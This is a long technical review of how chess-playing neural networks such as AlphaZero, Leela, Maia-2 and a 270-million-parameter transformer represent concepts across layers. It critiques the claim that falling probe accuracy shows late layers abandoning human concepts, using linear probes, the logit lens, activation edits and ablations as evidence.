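score = 2 × accuracy − 1

so guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. On this scale, the logistic probe's 79.6% for knight outposts in the 270-million-parameter network would be 0.59, and an accuracy of 60% would be 0.20.

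Each plot includes two baselines. At layer zero, the probe reads the network's input, and at training step zero, it reads a network with random parameters. Many concepts scored low on both baselines, so the trained network's layers had made these concepts easier to read. Probes for random targets scored zero everywhere.

### Nine concepts in AlphaZero

The profiles differ widely between concepts, as these examples from the trained network show:

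| Concept | What the label measures | Profile |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish 8's complete evaluation of the position | rises to its highest R², above 0.75, around layer 10 |
| Check | whether the side to move is in check | rises over the first layers |
| Queen capture | whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen | rises over the first layers |
| Mate threat | whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn | rises throughout the network |
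| Simple material difference | the difference in piece values, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen | rises with depth |
| Stockfish material | Stockfish's own valuation of the pieces, which also depends on the position and the stage of the game | early peak, then a fall |
| Stockfish imbalance | a comparison of the two sides' combinations of pieces, with a bonus for a pair of bishops | early peak, unreadable at the last layer |
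| Stockfish threats | a score for attacks on pieces, including undefended ones | early peak, then a steep fall |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | how many pawns stand on the same colour of square as a side's only bishop | low even at its best layer |

Probe scores most often rise with depth and then level off. McGrath and colleagues found that they typically stop rising after about layer 10. They conclude that the network has finished computing these concepts by then, and that later layers choose a move or compute features outside their list of concepts.

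The gradual rise for captures and checks is partly a result of the convolutions. A bishop on a1 can attack a queen on h8, but information about the two pieces starts at opposite corners of the board. McGrath and colleagues also looked for patterns in the activations directly, and found one for diagonal moves that covered three squares or fewer in the first layer. A probe there can detect only short-range captures. In a transformer, attention could connect the bishop and the queen in the first layer, so probe accuracy for the same concept might peak much earlier, and layer positions in the two kinds of network are not quite comparable.

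Many concepts start to become readable in AlphaZero around step 32,000 of a million training steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. Stockfish material becomes less readable in the later layers only after about 100,000 steps, when AlphaZero already plays well, whereas Stockfish imbalance declines in those layers at every stage of training. Two concepts can therefore have the same early peak in the finished network even though it developed differently, which probing only that network would not show.

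### Why two measures of material have opposite profiles

Simple material difference becomes easier to read in deeper layers, while Stockfish material becomes harder, even though both measure who has the stronger pieces. How a concept's readability changes across layers can therefore depend on the formula used to label it, not just on the general idea.

The score for the simple version rises even though a linear probe on the input could be perfect. A probe can easily read the total value of either side's pieces from the input. If the weights w₁ give one side's total and w₂ the other's, then w₁ − w₂ gives the difference exactly. The L1 penalty must therefore lower the probe's score on the input.

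The penalty probably matters more for the difference because the difference varies less. Each side starts with pieces worth 39 points and may have only 10 left in an endgame, but both usually lose pieces at a similar rate, so the difference stays small. The probe must still use weights for every type of piece on every square, and gains less accuracy in return. If a later layer stores the difference in a few numbers, the probe needs only a few weights, so its score rises.

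An L1 penalty can also lower a probe's accuracy when a layer spreads a concept over more numbers, even if a probe without the penalty would still work. This could have lowered the late-layer scores in the study by Lomasov and colleagues, whose probes also had an L1 penalty.

When McGrath and colleagues predicted the output of AlphaZero's value head from six Stockfish scores, material was a strong predictor despite its late fall, while imbalance contributed almost nothing. The late fall for imbalance therefore fits the idea that the concept plays no direct part in the evaluation. A better explanation for the fall in material is that AlphaZero assigns different values to pieces than Stockfish does. Its late layers can then keep a usable measure of material that no longer matches Stockfish's formula.

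A similar disagreement explains some of the errors for the total score. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate was furthest from Stockfish's. In all 12 of these where the probe's estimate was more favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search plays out exchanges before it evaluates a position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. The probe was wrong by Stockfish's label, but the activations contained useful information that the label left out.

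### Does complexity predict the layer?

Concepts in AlphaZero appear only partly in order of complexity, even though a network has to detect a piece before it can detect a threat from it. Check becomes readable in the early layers, while mate threat, which requires looking one move ahead, becomes more readable through to the last layer. But Stockfish's total score, which combines all of its other terms, is most readable halfway through the network, before mate threat is.

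Another exception is the bishop pair, which requires only that a side has a bishop on each colour of square. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) describes AlphaZero's plot for this concept as clearest in the middle to late layers.

*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies similar methods to networks trained to imitate human players of different strengths, including their mistakes, and reports a more orderly pattern. Simpler concepts were most readable in early layers, and complex ones emerged later. For many concepts, accuracy also increased with the strength of the players the network imitated. The abstract doesn't list the concepts or give accuracies, so it's hard to tell whether the study would class knight outposts or centre control as simple or complex.

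An outpost is more complex than a check because it involves both sides' pawns as well as the knight. Lomasov and colleagues found that outposts became harder to read after the first few layers of the 270-million-parameter network, the opposite of what we would expect from the human-like networks. One possible reason is that their probes detected something simpler, such as which piece moves. The larger network may also do more in its first two layers, especially since attention can gather the relevant pieces at once.

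The AlphaZero study has no exact counterpart to either concept. Stockfish's knight score gives extra points for outposts protected by pawns, but it also covers other features of knights. Stockfish's space score counts safe squares on the four central files in a side's own half, whereas the STS theme is about moving a piece into the centre.

### Networks with only two points to compare

The network that Stockfish uses to evaluate positions is much shallower than AlphaZero's. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) probed the network in Stockfish 14.1 at its input and after its first hidden layer. They labeled 100,000 positions using Stockfish's older, handwritten evaluation function. Accuracy rose for every concept, though barely for space. For "winnable", which lowers the score of endgames that are difficult to win, accuracy was more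 than four times as high after the first layer as at the input.

Pálsson and Björnsson link this to importance, since winnable was the second most important concept for predicting the network's output and space was among the least important. That is plausible for these two concepts, but the measurements can't show an early peak or a plateau. They didn't probe further because the later layers compress the information heavily and the network has eight sets of these layers, using one depending on how many pieces are left.

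Maia-2, which predicts the moves of human players with a given rating, processes the board with convolutions and then with two transformer layers. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) probed it for 172 concepts defined with rules, including control of squares, king safety and tactical patterns. The probes used the average of all token activations after each transformer layer, so this study also compares just two points in the network. Mean accuracy was 96.0% after the first layer and 95.9% after the second.

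These figures suggest a plateau, but they were measured after the convolutions, which may already have extracted most of the information about the concepts. An average over 172 concepts could also hide an early peak for some and a late rise for others. Still, the figures show no general fall like the one in the 270-million-parameter network, even though the second layer feeds directly into the choice of move.

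Jiao and colleagues varied only the rating that Maia-2 received as input, from below 1100 to 2000 or more. Across the 11 settings, the standard deviation of each concept's probe accuracy averaged just 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at one setting also worked well at the others. These results appear to conflict with the study of human-like engines, in which accuracy rose with skill for many concepts.

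The choice of concepts could account for the difference. *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced the network, reports that probe results changed with the skill setting for the overall evaluation of a position, but not for concepts unrelated to skill. Stronger players judge more accurately who stands better, while a beginner and a grandmaster would agree on whether a knight attacks a certain square. If the human-like engines were separate networks, differences in their training could also matter, whereas Jiao and colleagues kept every parameter of Maia-2 the same.

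Skill may change the network's processing even when probe accuracy stays constant. Litman switched off attention heads in Maia-3, an eight-layer successor, and found that higher rating settings shift the computation towards deeper layers.

### Reading a move from every layer of Leela

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined each layer of a chess transformer without fitting any concept labels. They used a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, which has one token for each square and learned from games that Leela played against itself. Their method, called the logit lens, works like this:

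1. Run the network on a position up to a chosen layer.
2. Set the contributions of all later attention and feed-forward steps to zero, but keep the operations that rescale the vectors.
3. Pass the resulting 64 vectors through the network's own policy head, which turns them into a probability for every legal move.

The result is the move the network would choose if it ended at that layer. Sandmann and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 14 and have them play a tournament against each other, always using the move with the highest probability.

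| Moves read after | Tournament rating | Average gain per layer since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| the input | 351 | |
| layer 0 | 609 | 258 |
| layer 5 | 993 | 77 |
| layer 10 | 1082 | 18 |
| layer 14 (complete network) | 2268 | 297 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, changes little until about layer 10 and then rises steeply. The policy head was trained on the final layer's output, so it can miss information that a middle layer stores in another form. The plateau between layers 5 and 10 therefore does not show that these layers do nothing or that concepts stay equally readable there.

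Suppose an activation at layer 7 is (3, 0) when there is an outpost and (−3, 0) when there isn't, and the policy head uses only the second number. The logit lens gives the same result in both cases, but a probe fitted at layer 7 can detect every outpost by putting all its weight on the first number. If a later layer copies the first number into the second, the outpost starts to affect the move read by the logit lens at that layer, although a probe could already detect it at layer 7.

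Other measurements support this reading of the middle layers. Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the possible moves with the complete network's ranking. The correlation stays close to zero through the middle layers and rises sharply only near the end. So although playing strength is stable across the middle layers, their choice of moves is still far from the final one.

Sandmann and colleagues also measured which evaluation concepts each layer's preferred moves favour, such as king safety or threats. In late layers, these moves increasingly favour safety over aggression. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two moves, the preferred move is a capture in the early layers, a check at layer 9, a quiet rook move at layer 12, and the correct knight sacrifice only in the final output.

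The trend towards safe moves doesn't show whether a king-safety probe would become more or less accurate with depth. King safety could be perfectly decodable from a layer where an attack that exposes the player's own king still ranks above safer moves.

The logit lens shows that in many puzzles a middle layer chooses the correct move and the complete network then chooses another one, which concept probes would miss. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, 87.3% of which involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the correct move is still the top choice after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward step must change the choice. Large changes can evidently happen in the last layer of a chess transformer, which is a reason to probe every layer instead of four.

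### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Network and study | Architecture | Training goal | Labels | Read-out point | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter network, Lomasov and colleagues | transformer, 16 or 18 layers | predict Stockfish's win percentage for a given move | one expert-chosen theme per position | mostly the move token, at four layers | early peak for all six concepts |
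| AlphaZero, McGrath and colleagues | convolutional, 20 layers | predict the moves that a search prefers and the result of the game | Stockfish 8 scores and programmed rules | all squares, at every layer | mostly rise and plateau, with some early peaks and late rises |
| Stockfish 14.1, Pálsson and Björnsson | small, shallow network | evaluate positions | Stockfish's handwritten scores and simple rules | the input and the first hidden layer | a rise between the two points |
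| Human-like engines, *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* | not specified | imitate human players | human chess concepts | activations at different depths | early peak for simple concepts, later for complex ones |
| Maia-2, Jiao and colleagues | convolutions, then two transformer layers | predict human moves at a given rating | 172 programmed rules | average of all tokens, after both transformer layers | almost no change |
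| Leela, Sandmann and colleagues | transformer, 15 layers | predict the moves that a search prefers and the result of the game | none for reading the moves | all squares, through the policy head | playing strength rises, levels off and rises again |

Some concepts also fade with depth in AlphaZero, so an early peak is not unusual. In the 270-million-parameter network, however, all six concepts peak early, from open files to pawn advances. This shared pattern is more likely to come from something that affects all six than from the nature of each concept.

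Architecture is unlikely to explain why concepts fade in the later layers. Attention could explain why probes can detect concepts in earlier layers than in AlphaZero, but the transformer and AlphaZero both carry information forward by adding to a running total, and Maia-2's transformer layers show no similar decline.

The training goal is a better explanation. AlphaZero's policy head needs information about where the pieces are because it must assign probabilities to moves from every square. The 270-million-parameter network only has to produce an estimate for one move, which it takes from the move token. Once the layers have used an outpost to adjust the estimate, the move token no longer needs to represent the outpost separately. At layer 15, few or no layers remain that could use it.

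If this is right, the concept could still be readable in the square tokens after it has faded from the move token. The sequence-aware probe, which reads all the tokens, also lost accuracy with depth, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because the probe performed poorly in general.

The labels could have a similar effect. If the probes partly identify the STS themes from the candidate move, the early peak may reflect the move rather than the concept. This can't happen in AlphaZero because its network receives no candidate move.

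The number of examples may also matter. McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to fit a probe with 16,384 weights for a numerical concept, or about six positions per weight. With 100 positive and 100 negative STS positions, five-fold cross-validation leaves 160 positions to fit 1,024 weights, or about one position for every six weights. A probe fitted to so few examples can find a concept only if the concept stands out clearly from everything else in the activation. If later layers add other information, accuracy can fall even though 100,000 examples would still be enough to find the concept.

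McGrath and colleagues' programmed concepts could help separate these explanations, because a computer can label as many positions as the researcher needs. A researcher could append a random legal move to each position and fit probes for these concepts at every layer of the 270-million-parameter network, once on the move token and once on the average of the 64 square tokens. If probe accuracy fell across the layers only at the move token, that would suggest the training goal was the cause. If it fell in neither case, the STS labels or the small number of examples would be the more likely cause.

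## Whether falling accuracy shows that the network leaves human concepts behind

Lomasov and colleagues conclude more from their curves than that probes do worse in late layers. They argue that the network thinks less like a human the better it gets at chess, and they call its late layers alien. Their argument has four steps:

1. Linear probes detect all six human concepts less accurately in late layers than in early ones.
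2. Human concepts are therefore less available in the late layers, which work with representations of another kind.
3. The late layers are responsible for the network's strong play.
4. The representations that win games therefore differ from those that match human thinking, and a network that gets better at chess moves away from human concepts.

Training rewards only accurate output, so nothing keeps the late layers close to human categories. This has been suggested as the cause of the falling accuracy, but the same training signal shapes every layer, so it can't explain by itself why the early layers match human concepts better. The explanation has to involve something that late layers do differently, and the obvious candidate is preparing the output.

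### The layers without a measurement

Accuracy falls across the four layers that Lomasov and colleagues probed. They write that they recorded activations at every layer, so they could probe the rest without running the network again.

The missing layers matter because Lomasov and colleagues describe a gradual change from human-like to alien thinking, whereas a sudden drop near the end would look more like a final conversion into a win estimate. If their count of 18 layers is right, accuracy could also recover after layer 15, the last one they probed. That seems unlikely, since separate concepts are even less useful to the network there, but their data can't rule it out.

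### Lost from one token or lost from the network

The next step goes from "the probe does worse" to "the concept is less available". A theorem called the data-processing inequality limits what this can mean. Let T be the label, such as outpost or no outpost, let X be the input text, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the activations of all 79 tokens after each layer. The mutual information I(T; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about T. Each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before, so

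I(T; X) ≥ I(T; R₁) ≥ I(T; R₂) ≥ …

The network can lose information about the board as it processes a position, but it can't add any. If a rule computes the outpost label from the board and half of the positions contain an outpost, the input already holds the full 1 bit of information about the label. A probe that works well at layer 5 therefore shows only that this information has become easier to read, not that the network has gained any.

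The layers may not lose any information about the position. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves this for sentences in the language model BERT, assuming that no two inputs produce the same activations. One could then recover the sentence from the activations, so both contain the same information. The assumption is just as plausible for a chess network that turns each position into 80,896 numbers. The proof doesn't account for the limited precision of computer arithmetic, so a real network could still lose some information.

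The inequality doesn't apply to one token followed from layer to layer, because attention brings in information from the other tokens. One layer can copy the outpost to the move token, and a later layer can cancel the copy by adding its negative:

| Stage | Outpost information at the move token | At all tokens together |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 bits, apart from what the move gives away | 1 bit |
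| After a layer copies the outpost to the move token | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| After a later layer cancels the copy | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A probe on the move token would show a rise and a fall here, while the square tokens held the outpost throughout.

The information a probe extracts is a different quantity from the information the activations contain. If a probe is right on a share p of balanced positions and errs equally often in both directions, its answers contain 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits about the label. That is 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and 0.03 bits at 60%, so the probe's answers at layer 15 may contain only a tenth as much information as its answers near the input. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes a measure for this kind of quantity. The measure accounts for how much training data the probe has, and it doesn't obey the data-processing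 inequality, so it can rise or fall from one layer to the next.

"Less available" is therefore accurate if it means "harder for this probe to extract from this many examples", but the argument holds only if the concept is less available to the network. The network's next layer can extract much more information than a linear probe fitted to a few hundred positions. It can use all 79 tokens and combine values in ways a weighted sum can't, and it was trained on 15.3 billion examples.

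### A change of form

A concept can also stay at the same token in a form that a linear probe misses, as the disc colours in Othello showed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports probe accuracy at eight successive depths of a network trained on Othello games:

| Probe | First depth | Second depth | Best | Last depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
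| Linear, black or white disc | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.4% |
| Small neural network, black or white disc | 63.4% | 88.6% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Linear, own or opponent's disc | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.6% | 99.5% |

Two of the three probes show that the network's representation of the board keeps improving almost to the end. The linear probe for disc colour, used alone, would lead a researcher to conclude that the network stops learning about the board after the second depth.

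Lomasov and colleagues did not fit a general non-linear probe to the move token. Their sequence-aware probe is non-linear, but it applies its ReLU to each of the 1,024 values separately and then adds the results. If a layer stored a bishop's file and rank in two separate values, neither this probe nor a linear one could compute the colour of the bishop's square.

Part of the drop in accuracy in Chess960 could also occur because the network represents the same concepts along different directions. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies transformers trained on more than one version of Othello and compares the directions that linear probes use in each version. For a variant called DelFlank, the cosine similarity between matching directions was about 0.67, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Applying a single rotation to all the directions at a layer raised the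 similarity above 0.90 in most layers, which shows that the network stored the board in much the same way for both games, apart from the rotation.

A probe carried from one game to the other would then pick up only about 67% of the signal. If its scores follow a normal distribution in each class and the other variation in the activations is equally large in every direction, the 79.6% accuracy of logistic regression on knight outposts would fall to about 71%. That is most of the drop to the 67.9% that Lomasov and colleagues measured in Chess960. The true effect may be smaller, because the directions in another variant, NoMidFlip, had a similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers, and Chess960 changes the starting position but hardly any rules.

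### A network that uses outposts and fails the probe

Suppose an engineer builds a small network by hand to judge moves by whether they create a knight outpost. It works in three stages:

1. Attention brings two numbers to the move token. One is 1 if the move puts a knight on an outpost and 0 otherwise. The other is an evaluation of everything else in the position, in centipawns.
2. A feed-forward step adds the two together, counting the outpost as 50 centipawns.
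3. The last layer converts the total into a win percentage with the Lichess formula and cancels all the other numbers.

In an otherwise equal position, an outpost raises the estimated win percentage from 50% to 54.6%. A probe after the first stage always identifies the outpost correctly. A probe after the last stage receives only the win percentage, and 54.6% could mean an outpost in an otherwise equal position or half a pawn's advantage for some other reason.

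If an outpost is worth 50 centipawns and the rest of the evaluation has a standard deviation of 200 centipawns in positions with and without one, the average evaluations of the two groups differ by 50/200 = 0.25 standard deviations. A probe using the best threshold would then classify Φ(0.125), or 55%, of positions correctly in a set split evenly between the two groups. If an outpost were worth a full pawn, the figure would be 60%. Both figures are within the 50 to 65% that Lomasov and colleagues report for layer 15.

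This network contains only a human concept and some arithmetic, and every estimate it makes depends on whether there is an outpost. Yet the argument from falling accuracy implies that it ends in an alien representation. The engineer could also build a second network that detects outposts in its first stage, then ignores them and judges moves by a rule no chess player would recognise. Both networks would have the same layer profile, so the profile can't show which one the real network resembles.

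The thought experiment explains why a concept should be hard to read at the very end, but accuracy in the real network seems to start falling well before that. If the network were still comparing outposts with other features at layer 10, the move token should keep them readable until then. Perhaps the network uses these concepts early, or perhaps the later layers add so much other information that a probe with few examples can't find them. Measuring accuracy at every layer would help show how much of the decline needs explaining.

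### Middle layers in language models

In language models, the last layer is often less useful for general purposes than an earlier one. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations from every layer of several models as input for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. Lomasov and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote *Layer by Layer*, cite it as evidence that layers specialise.

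Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the task the model was trained on, which for a model like Pythia is predicting the next token. This would not mean that such a model leaves human language behind in its last layers, because those layers produce human language.

Comparisons with the brain show a similar pattern. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies that use a language model's activations to predict human brain activity. Predictions from intermediate layers are often the most accurate. In the LLaMA models, accuracy peaks in a fairly early layer and then slowly declines, which is the closest of these results to the chess profile.

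Skean and colleagues, however, connect the peak in the middle layers with autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. Of the five image transformers they tested, the autoregressive one peaked in its middle layers, but the other four became steadily more accurate up to the last layers. The chess network has more in common with those four because it sees the whole position at once and predicts a single value. If it behaved like them, its accuracy would not have fallen.

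Part of the difference between the image and chess results may come from the training labels. One of the four image transformers was trained to name the category of an image, which is also what the probes tested. The chess equivalent would be a probe for the win percentage, which should be most accurate at the end of the network. But the other three image transformers were trained without labels, and their probe accuracy still rose with depth, so labels can't explain those results. The language-model results make the chess profile less surprising, but they don't explain it.

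### Late layers are not a stronger network

Another chess transformer provides good evidence that late layers matter for strong play. Sandmann and colleagues tested their Leela network on Lichess at bullet chess, a very fast form of the game. Moves read after layer 11 earned a rating of 1159, while the complete network's moves earned 2306. However, the last three layers depend on the output of the earlier ones, so they are not solely responsible for the added strength. The layers at which the changes occur also fit the argument badly. Leela's playing strength hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, whereas concept accuracy in the 270-million-parameter network declines smoothly from layer 2 to layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues did not measure playing strength by layer, so the two trends cannot be compared within the same network.

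Even if the curves matched, the conclusion about more capable models wouldn't follow, because the study examines one network with fixed parameters, and its capability never changes. Layer 5 is an unfinished stage of that network's computation, and training never prepared it to choose moves. It therefore can't represent a less capable model, even if a network cut off there plays worse and has more readable concepts.

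Testing a claim about what happens as networks improve requires comparing networks of different strength, such as copies saved during training, models of different sizes, or one model set to different skill levels. Skean and colleagues made the first two comparisons for Pythia, using checkpoints from the first training step to the last and sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. The middle layers compressed information more strongly in larger models and later in training.

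The existing comparisons in chess give mixed results. In AlphaZero's late layers, probe accuracy for Stockfish's measure of material fell only once the network already played well, as Lomasov and colleagues would predict, but most concepts didn't follow that pattern. Probe accuracy rose with skill for many concepts in the human-like engines and barely changed in Maia-2. In Maia-3, Litman found that raising the skill setting from 700 to 2500 moved the attention computation behind forks 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper. Researchers who compare accuracy at a single fixed layer could mistake such a shift for the loss of a concept, so they should compare it across all layers.

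Ruoss and colleagues have released the material for a direct test. They trained three networks on the same data and published the parameters:

| Parameters | Layers | Vector size | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 8 | 256 | 2025 | 88.9% |
| 136 million | 8 | 1,024 | 2259 | 94.5% |
| 270 million | 16 | 1,024 | 2299 | 95.4% |

The two larger networks differ only in depth, and a probe has the same number of weights in both. A researcher could fit probes at every layer of each. If accuracy falls because layers are close to the output, it should be low at the last layer (layer 8) of the 136-million-parameter network and still fairly high at layer 8 of the larger, stronger one. If greater playing strength causes a network to lose human concepts, the larger network should score lower even when the researcher compares the best layer of each, or layers equally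 far from the output.

The rating difference between these two networks is only 40 points, so the test would measure the effect of depth more than that of strength. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters adds 234 points, but it also changes the vector size and therefore the number of weights in a probe. More layers don't guarantee more strength, either. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small network without changing its number of parameters, the versions with 8 and 32 layers both solved 79.5% of puzzles, and the one with 16 layers solved 81.3%.

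### Three probes and six concepts

The best reply for Lomasov and colleagues is that their result is consistent. They report the same decline with three kinds of probe and across six concepts, from open files to pawn advances. Problems with the labels could have explained a decline for knight outposts alone, and problems with the fitting could have explained one that appeared only with logistic regression.

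A consistent decline across concepts rules out explanations that apply to only one probe or concept, but not those that apply to all of them. Every curve comes from the same few hundred positions, with the network's chosen move appended and an L1 penalty on the probe. Any concept the network uses also feeds into the same output. The hand-built outpost network would lose information about open files or centre control in its last layer in the same way. One would therefore expect a uniform decline whether the network abandons human concepts or finishes using them.

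The sequence-aware probe is the most useful part of this reply because it also reads the square tokens, so it could detect concepts that had merely left the move token. But it blends the squares before classifying, which can hide a signal. Suppose that the token for d5 holds a number that identifies an outpost there with 99% accuracy, and that the same number varies randomly and independently on all 64 squares. An equal blend of the squares contains the same signal with eight times as much noise, so accuracy drops to about 61%, which is close to this probe's score on knight outposts.

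Blending tokens doesn't have to reduce a probe's accuracy this much. The probes on Maia-2 read an average over all its tokens and were still about 96% accurate, probably because a probe with enough examples can use other values to remove much of the noise. The result from the sequence-aware probe is therefore some evidence, but a linear probe on the 64 square tokens, fitted to many thousands of positions, would provide much stronger evidence.

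The study also doesn't show that the late layers use "alien" concepts. Its probes failed to detect six human concepts there, but those layers could be using other human concepts that nobody probed for. In Leela, the late layers increasingly rank safe moves above aggressive ones, which any chess player would understand.

Strong players who reviewed the games of the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues also described its style in ordinary chess terms. They found that it sacrifices material for long-term gains, tends not to expose its own king, and pushes its wing pawns in the middlegame when conditions permit. This is weak evidence, since people would probably describe any strong player this way, however it worked internally. Still, two of the six concepts that supposedly fade are about advancing the wing pawns.

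The distinction affects how to address the problem. Lomasov and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training objective to preserve alignment with human concepts. In the hand-built network, such a term could force the last layer to keep the outpost number that it now cancels. The probe would then succeed at every layer, even though the network would evaluate every move exactly as before.

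## Whether the network uses a concept that a probe can read

Lomasov and colleagues start from the principle that if a network understands a concept, some direction in its activations must separate positions with the concept from positions without it. Even if that is right, a probe may find a direction that plays no part in the choice of move. To learn whether a concept affects the move, a researcher has to change something inside the network and measure the effect on the output.

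### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Maia-2, the network that imitates human players of a chosen rating, can fail to respond to a threat that a probe reads easily from its activations. Jiao and colleagues collected 1.15 million positions in which it blunders at its lowest skill setting and plays the best move at higher ones. Many of their concepts are threats to a particular piece, and a move addresses such a threat if it moves or defends the piece. At the settings where Maia-2 still played a wrong move, 93.7% of its moves failed to address the concept, although probes could read the concept almost perfectly.

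For this test, Jiao and colleagues kept only positions in which Maia-2's move at the lowest setting was a blunder that ignored the concept, so the percentage doesn't measure how often Maia-2 overlooks threats in general.

They also showed that the activations still held the information needed to choose better moves. They retrained only the last linear step, which turns activations into moves, for one concept at a time. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. A linear step can only reweight the numbers it receives, so the information must already have been in the activations. On positions about other concepts, the retrained step mostly did worse than the original.

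The opposite case is easier to build than to find in a trained network. Take the earlier example in which an activation holds a bishop's file and rank as x and y, each +1 or −1, and a linear probe can't reliably read the colour of the bishop's square. The next feed-forward step can compute

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y)

which is 2 on dark squares and 0 on light ones. If the network adds this number to its evaluation, every evaluation depends on a colour that the probe couldn't read one step earlier.

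A concept can also affect a move's probability without deciding which move the network plays. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela still looks ahead in forgotten puzzles, where a middle layer favors the correct move but the final output doesn't. In one puzzle, the correct move had a final probability of 5.8%. When they set to zero the single attention weight that carries information from the destination of the player's next move back to the destination of the current one, the probability fell to 1.0%. The look-ahead contributed to the output even though Leela played a different move, so a causal test should measure probabilities or evaluations as well as the chosen move.

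### Editing activations along a probe direction

One kind of causal test uses the probe's own weights. If adding them to an activation makes the network behave as though the concept were present, and subtracting them has the opposite effect, the network probably uses something close to what the probe reads.

Researchers first tested this with piece positions. Adam Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a network trained only on the written moves of games. According to Litman, Karvonen showed that the network represents the board and uses that representation in its computations. Karvonen also edited the network's representation of player skill, which improved its win rate.

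In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar measured the effect of board edits in nearly 500,000 cases. Their 12-layer network also receives only moves, so it has to infer the board position from them. For each square, they fitted a linear probe to identify which of the 12 kinds of piece it holds, or whether it is empty. Probe accuracy rose from 78% on the input embeddings to 95% at layers 6 to 8, and was still 94% at the last layer.

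Their test works like this:

1. Run the network on part of a game and find the piece it is most likely to move next, such as a white bishop on c1.
2. Take the probe's weights for a white bishop on c1, scale them to half the length of the normalised activation, and subtract them from the activation.
3. Let the network finish its computation and record its probabilities for the next token.
4. Add up the probabilities of all tokens that would belong to a legal move if c1 were empty.

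They call this sum the legal move probability mass. A perfect edit would bring it close to 100%. They compared edits based on linear probes with edits based on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. Ideally, each feature has a single, recognisable meaning.

| Edit | Board used to judge legality | Average probability on legal moves |
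|---|---|---|
| none | original | 99.7% |
| none | piece removed | 41.0% |
| linear probe | piece removed | 88.8% |
| sparse autoencoder | piece removed | about 41% |

The abstract calls the last two figures, 88% and 41%, success rates, but they are average probabilities. The unedited network also scores 41.0%, because it always gives some probability to moves by other pieces, so 41% isn't a partial success. The linear edits closed about four-fifths of the distance from 41.0% to 100%. The autoencoder edits closed almost none of it, even though they used the weights of a probe that could identify the contents of a square from the autoencoder features with up to 88% accuracy.

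The linear edit changed the network's top choice in 99.95% of cases, while a random vector of the same length changed it in 1.25%. The effect therefore came from the edit's direction, not just from disturbing the activation.

However, an edit that only made the network less likely to output c1 would also score well on this measure, without changing anything else about how the network represents the board. A separate example is more convincing. After the moves e2e4 and d7d5, the network assigned a probability of 75.8% to capturing the d5 pawn with the e4 pawn. Davis and colleagues edited the activations to move Black's pawns from d5 and e7 to d7 and e5, which leaves White's e4 pawn without a legal move. The probability of moving the e4 pawn became negligible, and the probability of moving the d2 pawn rose to 76%. Editing only the black pawns therefore changed the network's prediction for White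 in line with the rules of chess.

These probes all target piece locations, which affect which moves are legal. Removing a bishop makes its moves illegal, but removing a strategic concept such as a knight outpost makes no move illegal, so the effect of that edit needs another measure, such as the change in the estimated chance of winning.

The weights of an accurate probe can also be the wrong direction for an edit. Suppose one value in an activation is the outpost signal plus the material balance, and a second value is the material balance alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second from the first and reads the outpost perfectly. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers the second value, so the network receives a false material balance. If material is equal on average in positions with and without an outpost, the difference between the two groups' average activations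 is (1, 0). Editing along that direction changes only the outpost signal. A researcher should try both directions before concluding anything from an edit, especially if the edit fails.

### Removing attention heads

Ablation starts from a component of the network instead of a probe. The researcher removes what one attention head adds to the residual stream, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with the original output. If the output hardly changes, the network can produce nearly the same output without that head in that position.

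Litman did this in Maia-3 for knight forks, moves where a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. All the forks in the study attack the king and queen, so they win the queen. The results come from a forum post and a preprint, which cover different sizes of the network.

The post examines the smallest Maia-3, set to imitate very strong players. Litman used the logit lens, which applies the network's own output step to intermediate layers, to track the forking move's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability). This shows when the forking move becomes readable in the output, which is different from fitting a probe for the concept of a fork.

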